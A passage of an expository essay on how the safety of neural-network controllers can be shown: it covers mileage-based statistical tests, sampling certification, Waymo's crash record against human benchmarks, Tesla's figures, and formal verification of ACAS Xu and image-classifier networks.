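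After one death, the engineers who needed 69 million miles would need about 1.6 billion, according to the method's formula. They had said that the car was probably at least 100 times safer than a human driver, which allows for a car that is nearly perfect. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that they were wrong.

The weak point is the 90% figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that engineers could base it on a simple safety system that stops the car, is separate from the neural networks, and can be checked by conventional methods. They would also consider how often similar systems, checked in the same way, later turned out to have dangerous faults. The figure is plausible for a system that only has to stop a car in an industrial yard, but much harder to justify for a robotaxi whose path-checking layer is partly learned, as Waymo's is. Fleet operators also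 have an incentive to be overconfident, because greater confidence shortens the required test.

### Certifying a network by sampling

Testers can sample the network's inputs directly instead of driving. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority set an acceptable probability of failure and a range of conditions. A statistical tool called RoMA would then check the network without access to its weights.

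RoMA makes many copies of one picture, each with small random changes up to a fixed size. For each copy, it records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and rescales them if they don't. It uses the curve to calculate how often a random change would push the network's confidence in a wrong answer over a chosen threshold. An extended version, gRoMA, repeats this for many pictures of the same kind of object and averages the results.

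On small versions of the collision-avoidance network ACAS Xu, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. But the estimates rely heavily on the assumption that the network's scores follow a bell curve. A few thousand samples can show that the curve fits in the middle, but not far out in the tail, where a once-in-a-billion failure lies and there are no samples. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always follow the curve.

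Averaging over pictures also limits the precision. gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality, by which about 1.84/*m*² samples are enough to estimate an average to within a margin *m* with 95% confidence. A margin of one percentage point takes about 18,400 pictures, and one in a billion would take more than a billion billion.

A more basic gap for a car is that gRoMA only tests slightly altered versions of pictures that the network has already classified correctly, so a child whom the network fails to detect would not count against its score. The method can usefully show that a braking system is insensitive to camera noise, but it can't replace testing on new scenes.

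It is doubtful that software can meet verifiable numerical standards, although Levy and Perl cite aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours as proof that complex systems can. Littlewood and Strigini quote the avionics software guidance of their time, which set no numerical limits for software errors because no available method could measure them with enough confidence.

### What an update does to old miles

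Everything so far assumes that the controller stays the same. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving 12 hours a day at 25 mph, would take about ten months to cover 275 million miles. To keep the test valid, the company would have to leave its software unchanged throughout, even if it found that the cars were passing stopped school buses. Waiting to fix the problem would be reckless, but once the company installs a fix, the miles already driven are only a test of the old controller.

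Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can also make a system worse by any amount, although most models of software improvement assume that fixes work. They also consider how much a developer's past successes should count. If an observer starts with no opinion and sees *n* successes in a row, the probability of another is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten good releases, the eleventh would have about a 92% chance of being good, which is poor for a fleet carrying half a million people a week.

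Miles driven by an old version still count as evidence that a new one is safe. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much they count for the car that had driven 69 million miles without a death. If engineers are certain that the new version is no more dangerous, they need no new miles. If they are 99% sure, they need about 19 million more. If they are 80% sure, they need about 170 million more, which exceeds the original test, because their 90% confidence in the design applied to the old version and all they know about the new one is that it is probably no worse.

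The same figures apply when a company moves an unchanged car to another city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) treats each software release as a sudden change in the risk that an insurer covers. Its model estimates crash rates by combining a city's own record with the records of other cities and software versions. In four American cities, the city's own record had a weight of 0.12 to 0.46, and the combined data had the rest. Combining the records predicted crashes much better than treating each city separately.

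An insurer can use such an estimate because it needs the average cost of crashes and can raise its price next year. The model assumes that releases vary around a common average, usually by modest amounts, so it gives a very low probability to a release that makes crashes ten times as frequent. A regulator has to worry about that kind of release.

The number of old miles that should count therefore depends on what changed. Littlewood and Strigini would give old miles the most credit after a small change to a system whose parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. A new speed limit for one stretch of road meets that condition, but a retrained network doesn't, because retraining can change its response to anything. Engineers can run the old and new versions on the same recordings and look for scenes where they choose different paths. If the two agree almost everywhere, the old miles are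 good evidence about the new version's safety in the recorded scenes. They are weaker evidence about rare scenes that the old version handled safely but nobody kept recordings of, and no evidence about scenes that neither version has encountered.

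## What the record of driverless cars shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, with no human driver on board. Kalra and Paddock's test requires about 275 million miles without any deaths or software changes, and Waymo's record includes both. The record is not enough to determine how often the cars kill people, but it includes enough injuries to compare their injury rate with that of human drivers.

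Waymo's latest results as of late November 2026, published on 24 September, cover Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reports an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Someone is seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

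These rates amount to about 183 injury crashes for Waymo, against about 1,024 for average human drivers over the same distance. Crashes with a serious injury or a death total about three for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. All these totals include crashes that were somebody else's fault. Waymo's announcement claims that at least 841 people avoided an injury, but 841 is the difference between the two totals of injury crashes, so the claim depends on the accuracy of the benchmark for human drivers.

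*L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 67 million miles in Los Angeles, and that human drivers would have had 11 over the same distance. If Waymo's cars were only as safe as human drivers, the chance of having none would be *e*⁻¹¹, or about one in 60,000, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

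### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Operators of automated cars must report to NHTSA any crash that causes an injury or deploys an airbag, and many minor ones. Waymo takes data on its own crashes from these reports and data on human drivers' crashes from state police records. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026), Waymo's Kristofer Kusano said his team keeps only the police-recorded crashes that involved similar types of vehicle on surface streets in the areas where Waymo operates.

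Waymo then weights the human rate by where its own cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles downtown. Their average is three. A robotaxi fleet that drives three-quarters of its miles downtown should be compared with a human rate of five.

Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human-driven cars collide, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles, whereas a robotaxi that collides with someone else's car adds only one vehicle to the robotaxi total. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the lower number would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it is.

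The most debatable step is Waymo's correction for injury crashes that people don't report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by almost half. Without this correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's injury rate would be 74% lower than the benchmark instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

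Kusano and colleagues (2025) used these methods in a peer-reviewed paper on Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles. They divided crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. This was also true in the 2026 data, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes of this type, against 404 for the benchmark. Waymo had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48% below the benchmark of 169, and these now make up nearly half of its injury crashes.

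A robotaxi can do little to avoid being hit from behind, other than not braking without reason. In Denver in August 2026, a driver hit the car in front and pushed it into a stopped Waymo. Both drivers claimed the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no reason, while the company said the car was yielding to a pedestrian, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. The police cited the rear driver for following too closely.

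### What insurers and other researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, has studied whether other drivers hit Waymo's cars unusually often. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of crashes in the federal files and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Per mile, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes that met this standard than human drivers in the same areas and years. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often. If abrupt braking causes some of the crashes in which they are rear-ended, it hasn't made such crashes more common overall.

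Teoh and colleagues limit their results to the driverless cars they studied, and the benefit may vary by place. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles. Most of that difference arises because human drivers have more than two and a half times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Los Angeles.

Insurance claims are useful evidence because they come from people seeking money from Waymo and don't depend on the company's own reports. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), working for the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compared claims from 3.8 million miles of Waymo driving with those of human drivers. Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. A second study covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared only with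 human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer brakes and driver aids explain very little of the difference.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared types of crash without using mileage, which most companies don't publish. Jang used a language model to sort operators' crash reports into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes. Among driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, the share in which one car turned across another's path was less than half the share among human drivers' crashes. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share. In the more serious rear-end collisions, other vehicles ran into the driverless car about eight times as often as it ran into them.

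Jang's method compares the mix of crash types, so it can't show whether driverless cars crash less often. A fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. Waymo also accounted for 79% of the driverless crashes, so the results are weak evidence about other companies.

But Jang found a weakness in the written accounts that Teoh and colleagues relied on. In 512 crashes, another part of the federal report named a police agency, yet the language model judged 240 of them too minor to report, nearly always because the written account didn't mention the police. Human readers could make the same mistake. However, the true number of reportable crashes would have to be about three times the institute's count to cancel a 68% reduction.

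### Objections to the comparison

Waymo supplies both its crash reports and its mileage, and companies have an incentive to leave crashes out or play them down. Waymo publishes the federal identifier of each crash so that others can check its count. It would have had to hide more than four injury crashes for every one it reported to make an average record look like an 82% reduction, and many of the injured people would have had reason to complain. A few omissions would matter more for serious crashes, since there are only about three. But even if Waymo had missed another three, the serious-crash rate would still be 90% below the benchmark.

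The cars drive on mapped streets in cities with hardly any snow. The human benchmark comes from the same places, so the comparison is reasonable there but doesn't extend to snowier cities. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the benchmark doesn't account for the time of day because the available human mileage is an annual average. Matthew Raifman, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that the cars are probably safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only within the areas where they are allowed to operate today.

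Waymo's crash record leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them. The Straits Times reported that California barred the cars from freeways in November 2026, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" there. That finding is compatible with an excellent average on city streets. Even with freeway data, a crash record would not have included the dangerous driving in construction zones that led to the ban, because it caused no collisions.

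Drunk, tired and distracted drivers raise the human injury rate with which Waymo's cars are compared. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive in each city. It has separately compared its cars' collision avoidance with that of a modeled driver who is unimpaired and watching the danger. If excluding drunk, tired and distracted drivers halved the human injury rate, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower. Careful drivers would need an injury rate less than a fifth of the human average to match Waymo's.

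The record combines many software versions, so the current one may be better or worse than the average. Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so recent versions account for much of the record. The reduction in injury crashes has also been stable, at 80% over the first 7.1 million miles and 82% over 271 million. That makes a sudden deterioration less likely, but a bad update could do considerable harm before it changed the average. Updates meant to fix a problem can also fall short. NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo's 2025 fix to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses worked, because most of the incidents came after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

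The cars can also request help from remote workers, so their record reflects the work of the support staff as well as the software. An outside audit found that Waymo's remote assistance follows the industry's best practices. A worker hundreds of miles away can advise a car stopped by a blocked lane, but is unlikely to react in time when a child runs into the road. Remote help may therefore be why the cars get stuck less often, but it can't account for most of the crashes they avoid. A company that copied the software without the staff could not expect the same record.

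A less familiar objection is that many of the cars are empty. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 carried no passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Jang found that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes cause an injury. It doesn't explain the difference in how often airbags open, which is just as large, because a Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

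### Fatal crashes

Three fatal crashes are known to have involved driverless Waymo cars, and the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. In January 2025, a human driver in a Tesla caused a pile-up in San Francisco that killed a 27-year-old and a dog, according to Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026). One of the cars hit was an empty Waymo. Later that year in Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn into a car park.

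The third death was in Dallas in August 2026, when an SUV hit a man who had walked into the road late at night. Police say he then fell into the opposite lane, where a Waymo car hit him. Waymo says he struck the left rear of its car, which had detected him and slowed to about 5 mph. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* reports both accounts.

The number could rise. On 16 November 2026, a speeding vehicle hit one of two Waymos stopped at an intersection in Phoenix, leaving one person with life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

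Two of the three deaths occurred within the 271 million miles. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. With two deaths, the 95% confidence interval for the death rate runs from about a twelfth of the national rate to more than twice it. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths because it has not driven enough miles.

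If the Dallas death is also counted, Waymo would need about 711 million miles under Kalra and Paddock's method to show that its death rate is no higher than the national one. At 50 million miles a quarter, it would get there in the second half of 2028 if there were no more deaths. Excluding deaths that were other people's fault would reduce Waymo's total to zero, but a fair human benchmark would then also have to exclude deaths in crashes where the driver was not at fault.

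Waymo's researchers also gathered indirect evidence by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating a Waymo in place of one of the cars. The simulated Waymo avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but the study covers only one suburb and crashes that people caused, so it could not reveal new kinds of fatal mistakes that a Waymo might make.

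### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a tall SUV and suffered minor injuries. It said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

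In its comparison, Waymo assumes that the human driver would also have been doing 17 mph. A careful driver might already have slowed down on seeing a school, children and parked cars. Braking distance increases with the square of the speed, so a car doing 15 mph that braked just as hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching the child. NHTSA opened an investigation into the crash, and into whether the car had been cautious enough for its surroundings.

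A driverless car can react quickly but anticipate poorly, and crash totals don't measure the two separately. Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians by June 2026, compared with the 93 predicted by the benchmark. They clearly hit fewer people than average drivers do, but some of the seven crashes might still have been avoidable.

### Tesla's figures

Most of Tesla's published crash figures come from cars with a human at the wheel. In November 2025 Tesla claimed that cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) drove about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for American drivers in general. Tesla counts a crash if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact, so the count includes crashes in which the driver took over at the last moment.

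But the driver may have prevented many other crashes. Suppose the software alone would crash once every 10,000 miles, and drivers prevented all but one in 1,000 of those crashes. The cars would then go 10 million miles between crashes, even though the software would be far too dangerous to use without a driver. Drivers also decide when to use the system, and may switch it off in heavy rain or confusing roadworks. If Tesla compared its cars with similar cars on similar roads, the figures could show that a Tesla and an attentive driver are safe together, but not that the driver is unnecessary.

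Outsiders know much less about Tesla's driverless service. No study comparable to Waymo's or the insurance institute's is publicly known, and Jang's comparison period ended before the service began. The Los Angeles Times reported in October 2026 that Tesla was extending its hours in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. Asked why it couldn't run later, Elon Musk said the company was working on avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Tesla's cars have no lidar, which supplies its own light and so doesn't need street lamps. Tesla could use its own driverless miles, broken down by light and place, to show whether cameras can make up for the lack of lidar.

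### Other controllers and aircraft

Waymo's cars rely on neural networks that nobody can read, yet they have injured people much less often than human drivers on the same streets. This is strong evidence that an opaque system can drive safely. But the networks work alongside lidar, radar, detailed maps, a layer that checks each path, and remote staff, and the crash totals don't show how much each contributes. Because the totals are evidence for the whole service, a company that leaves out one of these parts has to show that its own cars are still safe.

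Lidar does not guarantee that a self-driving car is safe. In 2018 an Uber test car with lidar and a human safety driver killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In 2023 a driverless Cruise car, also equipped with lidar, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told the Los Angeles Times that cars with the best current technology have fewer collisions than human drivers, but that nobody can yet say this of the whole industry.

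Aviation has no comparable record because aircraft makers must provide evidence of safety before an aircraft enters service, and no airline has carried passengers on a plane flown by a learned controller. Research aircraft with learned controllers have flown far too few hours to measure the rate of rare failures, and they often had a pilot on board who could intervene.

Even if a neural network were allowed to fly airliners, testing its safety against that of human pilots would take much longer than the same test takes for cars. Waymo could show a difference within a few years because human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over the distance its cars drove. American airlines had about 0.2 deaths per 10 billion passenger-miles between 2000 and 2010, and airliners seldom have the minor collisions that make up most of a robotaxi's record. A network could fly passengers for years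 without an accident, but that wouldn't show it was safer than human pilots, who would probably have had no accidents either.

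## Proving properties of a network mathematically

Engineers can sometimes use formal verification to prove, without driving or flying anything, that a network will never give a certain output. They start with a network *N* whose weights are fixed, a set of inputs *X* and a set of acceptable outputs *Y*, and try to prove that *N*(*x*) lies in *Y* for every *x* in *X*. A program called a verifier searches for a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in *X* that leads to an unacceptable output. It may run out of time before finding either.

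Unlike a series of tests, a proof covers every input in the set, even if there are infinitely many.

### A proof small enough to do by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and two units whose outputs it adds up:

*y* = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) + max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

An engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The quickest method, interval bounds, finds the range of each unit separately. Both *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 lie between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs at most 1 and *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too high to prove the claim. The method overestimates because the units can't both output 1 at once. The first does so only when *x*₂ is 0, and the second only when *x*₂ is 1.

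The engineer can instead consider separately whether each unit is on or off.

| First unit | Second unit | Formula for *y* | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 1 |
| Off | On | *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 | 1 |
| On | On | 2*x*₁ − 1 | 1 |

Within each case the formula is linear, and computers can find the maximum of a linear formula quickly. The four cases cover every input, so *y* never exceeds 1. This proves the claim, which set a higher limit. If the engineer had tried to prove that *y* never exceeds 0.9, the verifier could have returned *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0 as a counterexample.

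### Why the search can explode, and how verifiers prune it

Splitting runs into the same problem as testing every combination of units: each further unit can double the number of cases.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that finding a counterexample is an NP-complete problem. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. But finding one is as hard as solving any of a large family of problems in logic, scheduling and other fields, and nobody knows a method that is always fast for any of them. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. If *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, the formula 1 − max(0, 1 − *a* − *b* − *c*) equals 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network built from such pieces reaches a chosen output only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was always fast could also solve every such puzzle quickly.

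This result is about the worst case, and verifiers can often avoid most of the search. One technique replaces the bend in each unit with a straight line above it. When *z* is between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2. Applying this bound to both units in the example cancels *x*₂ and shows that *y* is at most *x*₁ + 0.5, which proves the limit of 1.5 without considering any cases.

A limit of 1.2 requires some splitting. If the first unit is off, *y* is at most 1, and the verifier can ignore the second unit. If the first unit is on, the straight-line bound is still 1.5, so the verifier splits on the second unit too. This makes three cases to check instead of four. In a large network, a good bound can rule out millions of cases at once. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning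 tool, α,β-CROWN, combines such bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors.

### Replacing a collision-avoidance table

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, was an early target for these methods. It chooses among five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). Its designers had worked out the best advisory for a great many encounters and stored the results in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which was too large for many aircraft computers.

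Researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, with one network for each combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has 300 units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. Together they take up less than 3 megabytes.

Katz and colleagues wrote a verifier, Reluplex, and used it to check ten properties. Reluplex first allows a unit's input and output to be inconsistent, then corrects them. It splits the problem into cases where the unit is on or off only if the same unit keeps needing correction. After it had split on about 10% of the units, the bounds on the remaining units' values were often enough to determine whether each was on or off.

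| Property | Networks checked | Result | Time for those with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder close, straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
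| Intruder close, straight ahead and moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
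| Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| Distant intruder, tested on another network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

The two false properties had different explanations. After a "weak left" advisory, one network's output differed from the table it was meant to copy, and the researchers planned to retrain it. The other property failed because "clear of conflict" got the worst score in 35 networks. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The written property was too strict. A verifier can reveal this kind of validation mistake, but people must decide whether the property or the network is wrong.

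Verifiers have become much faster since then. The 2026 competition included the same ten properties and 45 networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question, though some questions had originally taken days.

### Why correct decisions can still end in a collision

The proof about an intruder approaching from straight ahead covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. At those speeds, the gap between them closes from 1,800 to 1,500 feet in about 0.16 seconds. ACAS Xu issues an advisory once a second, so it might not issue one in that time. If it did, the aircraft would be less than a second from colliding.

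More generally, proving that each advisory is reasonable does not prove that the flight is safe. Suppose an intruder is straight ahead, so that turning left and turning right are equally good. If a network advised "weak left" one second and "weak right" the next, each advisory would be defensible, but the aircraft would fly almost straight on. A proof that a flight is safe has to cover the whole loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the network's next inputs.

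Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, developed a method for proving that a system controlled by neural networks is safe. In their ACAS Xu model, the aircraft detects an intruder 8,000 feet away, and coming within 500 feet counts as a collision. The method starts with a set of possible encounters. It calculates a region that is certain to contain every position the aircraft could reach in the next second, finds every advisory the networks could give there, and repeats. If no region touches the 500-foot collision zone, no encounter in the starting set can end in a collision.

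The regions are deliberately too large, and the excess can build up until a safe system looks dangerous. Engineers can divide the starting set into smaller pieces, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the aircraft. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, avoid much of this work by waiting until the vehicle is operating and checking only the states it could reach soon.

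In the 2022 paper *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran showed that the early ACAS Xu networks could steer an aircraft into a collision. They worked backwards from collisions to find the encounters that could lead to them. Their assumptions favoured the system: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory at once, and the intruder flew straight.

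Five years of proofs about those networks had not ruled this out, because nearly all the proofs concerned one advisory at a time. Bak and Tran's finding applies to the prototype networks, not to the ACAS Xu standard that industry later adopted. It also shows that when engineers ask the right question, formal methods can find such encounters, which random simulation could easily have missed.

### Safety nets

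The ACAS Xu table is a complete written specification, which few networks have. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center trained networks to imitate the tables of HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. Both are simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. They then compared the networks' answers with every entry in the tables and stored the correct answer for each error in a small extra table, the safety net. In flight, the software looks in the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

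The HCAS networks got 99.65% of the 2.15 million entries right, leaving about 7,500 to correct. The VCAS networks got 97.77% right, leaving about 810,000. The complete HCAS system took up about 5 megabytes and the complete VCAS system about 223. Christensen and colleagues say a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. The networks' opacity hardly matters here, because the researchers know the output for every input the software can supply.

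However, real encounters fall between the table's entries. HCAS has 41 values for the direction of the intruder, or one about every 9 degrees, and the software rounds each measurement to the nearest value. The system is guaranteed to give the right answer for the rounded encounter, but that answer may not be right for the actual one. An earlier safety net by another team used formal verification to check whole regions instead of points, but only for one pair of speeds.

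Scale is also a problem. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering ACAS Xu's full range would take about 1.2 billion entries per network, over 20,000 times as many as in their version. Even a network that matched its table perfectly would be only as safe as the table, so engineers would still need to analyse whole flights.

### When the inputs are pictures

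The inputs to a collision-avoidance network are quantities such as distance and speed, so an engineer can easily write down a range for each. A camera picture, however, consists of thousands of brightness values that mean little individually. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues from Boeing and Imperial College London compared the two kinds of input by applying one verifier, Venus, to two networks that Boeing had developed.

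One network decides whether an aircraft should abandon a landing at an airport without a control tower. It has 256 hidden units and eight inputs, which give the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of another vehicle. The researchers used Venus, a verification program, to check whether small changes to the inputs could reverse the network's decision in 50 situations that ended in a collision and 50 that didn't. With the largest change they tried, the decision stayed the same in all 50 safe situations and in 45 of the 50 dangerous ones. In the other five, the altered inputs may have described a situation with no collision, in which case the network was right to change its decision. Each check took less than a second.

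The other network sorts pictures taken from an aircraft into people, vehicles and unfamiliar objects. It has about 100,000 units, and each picture contains 195,075 numbers. For 20 pictures it classified correctly, the researchers asked whether its answer would stay the same if every number could change by up to a given amount.

| Largest change to each number | Proved | Counterexample found | No answer after two hours |
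|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Brightness in such networks usually runs from 0 to 1. If it does here, the smallest step in an ordinary digital photograph is about 0.004, so the proofs cover changes too small for such a photograph to record. For changes of 0.01, or two to three steps, Venus proved nothing and found counterexamples for half the pictures, including one of a vehicle, which the network then classed as unfamiliar.

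Researchers have checked a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. They place a second network in front of it, a generator that draws a picture of the taxiway from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs, so an engineer can ask about every position within a certain distance of the centre line without setting limits on individual pixels. In the 2026 competition, verifiers had to show that the steering command stayed close to a simple linear formula.

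This gives engineers a property they can write down and a pilot can make sense of. But a proof of it covers only the images the generator can produce. If the generator never produces an image of a wet taxiway at sunset, the steering network could still fail on one.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

The competition grew from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to eleven in 2026. The largest network in 2026 was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but it was exceptional, and some of the 18 questions about it allowed only a single pixel to change. Three networks that read traffic signs had about 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, and each ACAS Xu network had about 13,000. Vision transformers, a type of network common in vision-language models, had only about 70,000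 because the organisers of that test had shrunk them to make proofs feasible.

Car companies rarely publish the size of their networks. But Waymo's system includes a vision-language model, and such models usually have billions of parameters. A model with two billion parameters would be over 14 times as large as the largest network in the competition and nearly 30,000 times as large as the competition's vision transformers.

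Engineers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but it then tends to make more mistakes. One competition network sorts small photographs into ten categories, such as cars, ships and frogs. It classified 83.5% of them correctly, and a verifier could prove that for 66% of them, no change of up to two brightness steps per pixel would make it wrong. When the researchers trained the same design to withstand changes of eight steps, the figures fell to 57% and 35%. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of the same photographs correctly. Few people would accept a car that misidentified many more objects in exchange for a proof about small changes in brightness.

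Verifiers are software and can have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a false proof is much harder to detect, so some of the competition's questions contain hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. The tool that came second in 2026 was written over two months with an AI coding assistant, so engineers who rely on its proofs also have to validate the tool itself.

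### What nobody can write down

Even an unlimited verifier could only prove a property that someone had stated mathematically. An engineer would like to prove that a car's network brakes for every picture that contains a pedestrian within stopping distance, but nobody can define "pedestrian" as a set of conditions on pixels.

Researchers often prove that a network's answer stays the same for all pictures whose pixels differ only very slightly from those of a given picture, which rules out some adversarial examples. But if a child in the picture takes one step to the left, thousands of pixels can change by large amounts, and the proof no longer covers the new picture. Proofs for a million photographs and their close variants would still leave out nearly all the pictures a car's cameras will take.

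Defenders of formal verification can reply that even a narrow proof rules out a whole class of failures, which no number of tests can do. A verifier checking every coat brightness from 0 to 1 would have found the small braking network's error at once, even if nobody had suspected that grey coats were a problem.

This reply is strongest for the parts of a controller whose inputs are measured quantities. Engineers could try to prove that a path planner never plans a turn too sharp for the car's speed, or that it never brakes less when an obstacle is closer. Collins Aerospace contributed similar properties to the competition, for networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. One is that the estimate should move in only one direction as certain readings change.

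For a system such as ACAS Xu, properties of this kind could cover most of what the network does, if engineers also analyse whole flights. They cover much less of what a robotaxi does. Engineers could prove that a planner brakes for every pedestrian on its list of detected objects, and the car could still hit a child whom the camera network failed to detect.

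## Whether explanations of a network's decisions justify trust

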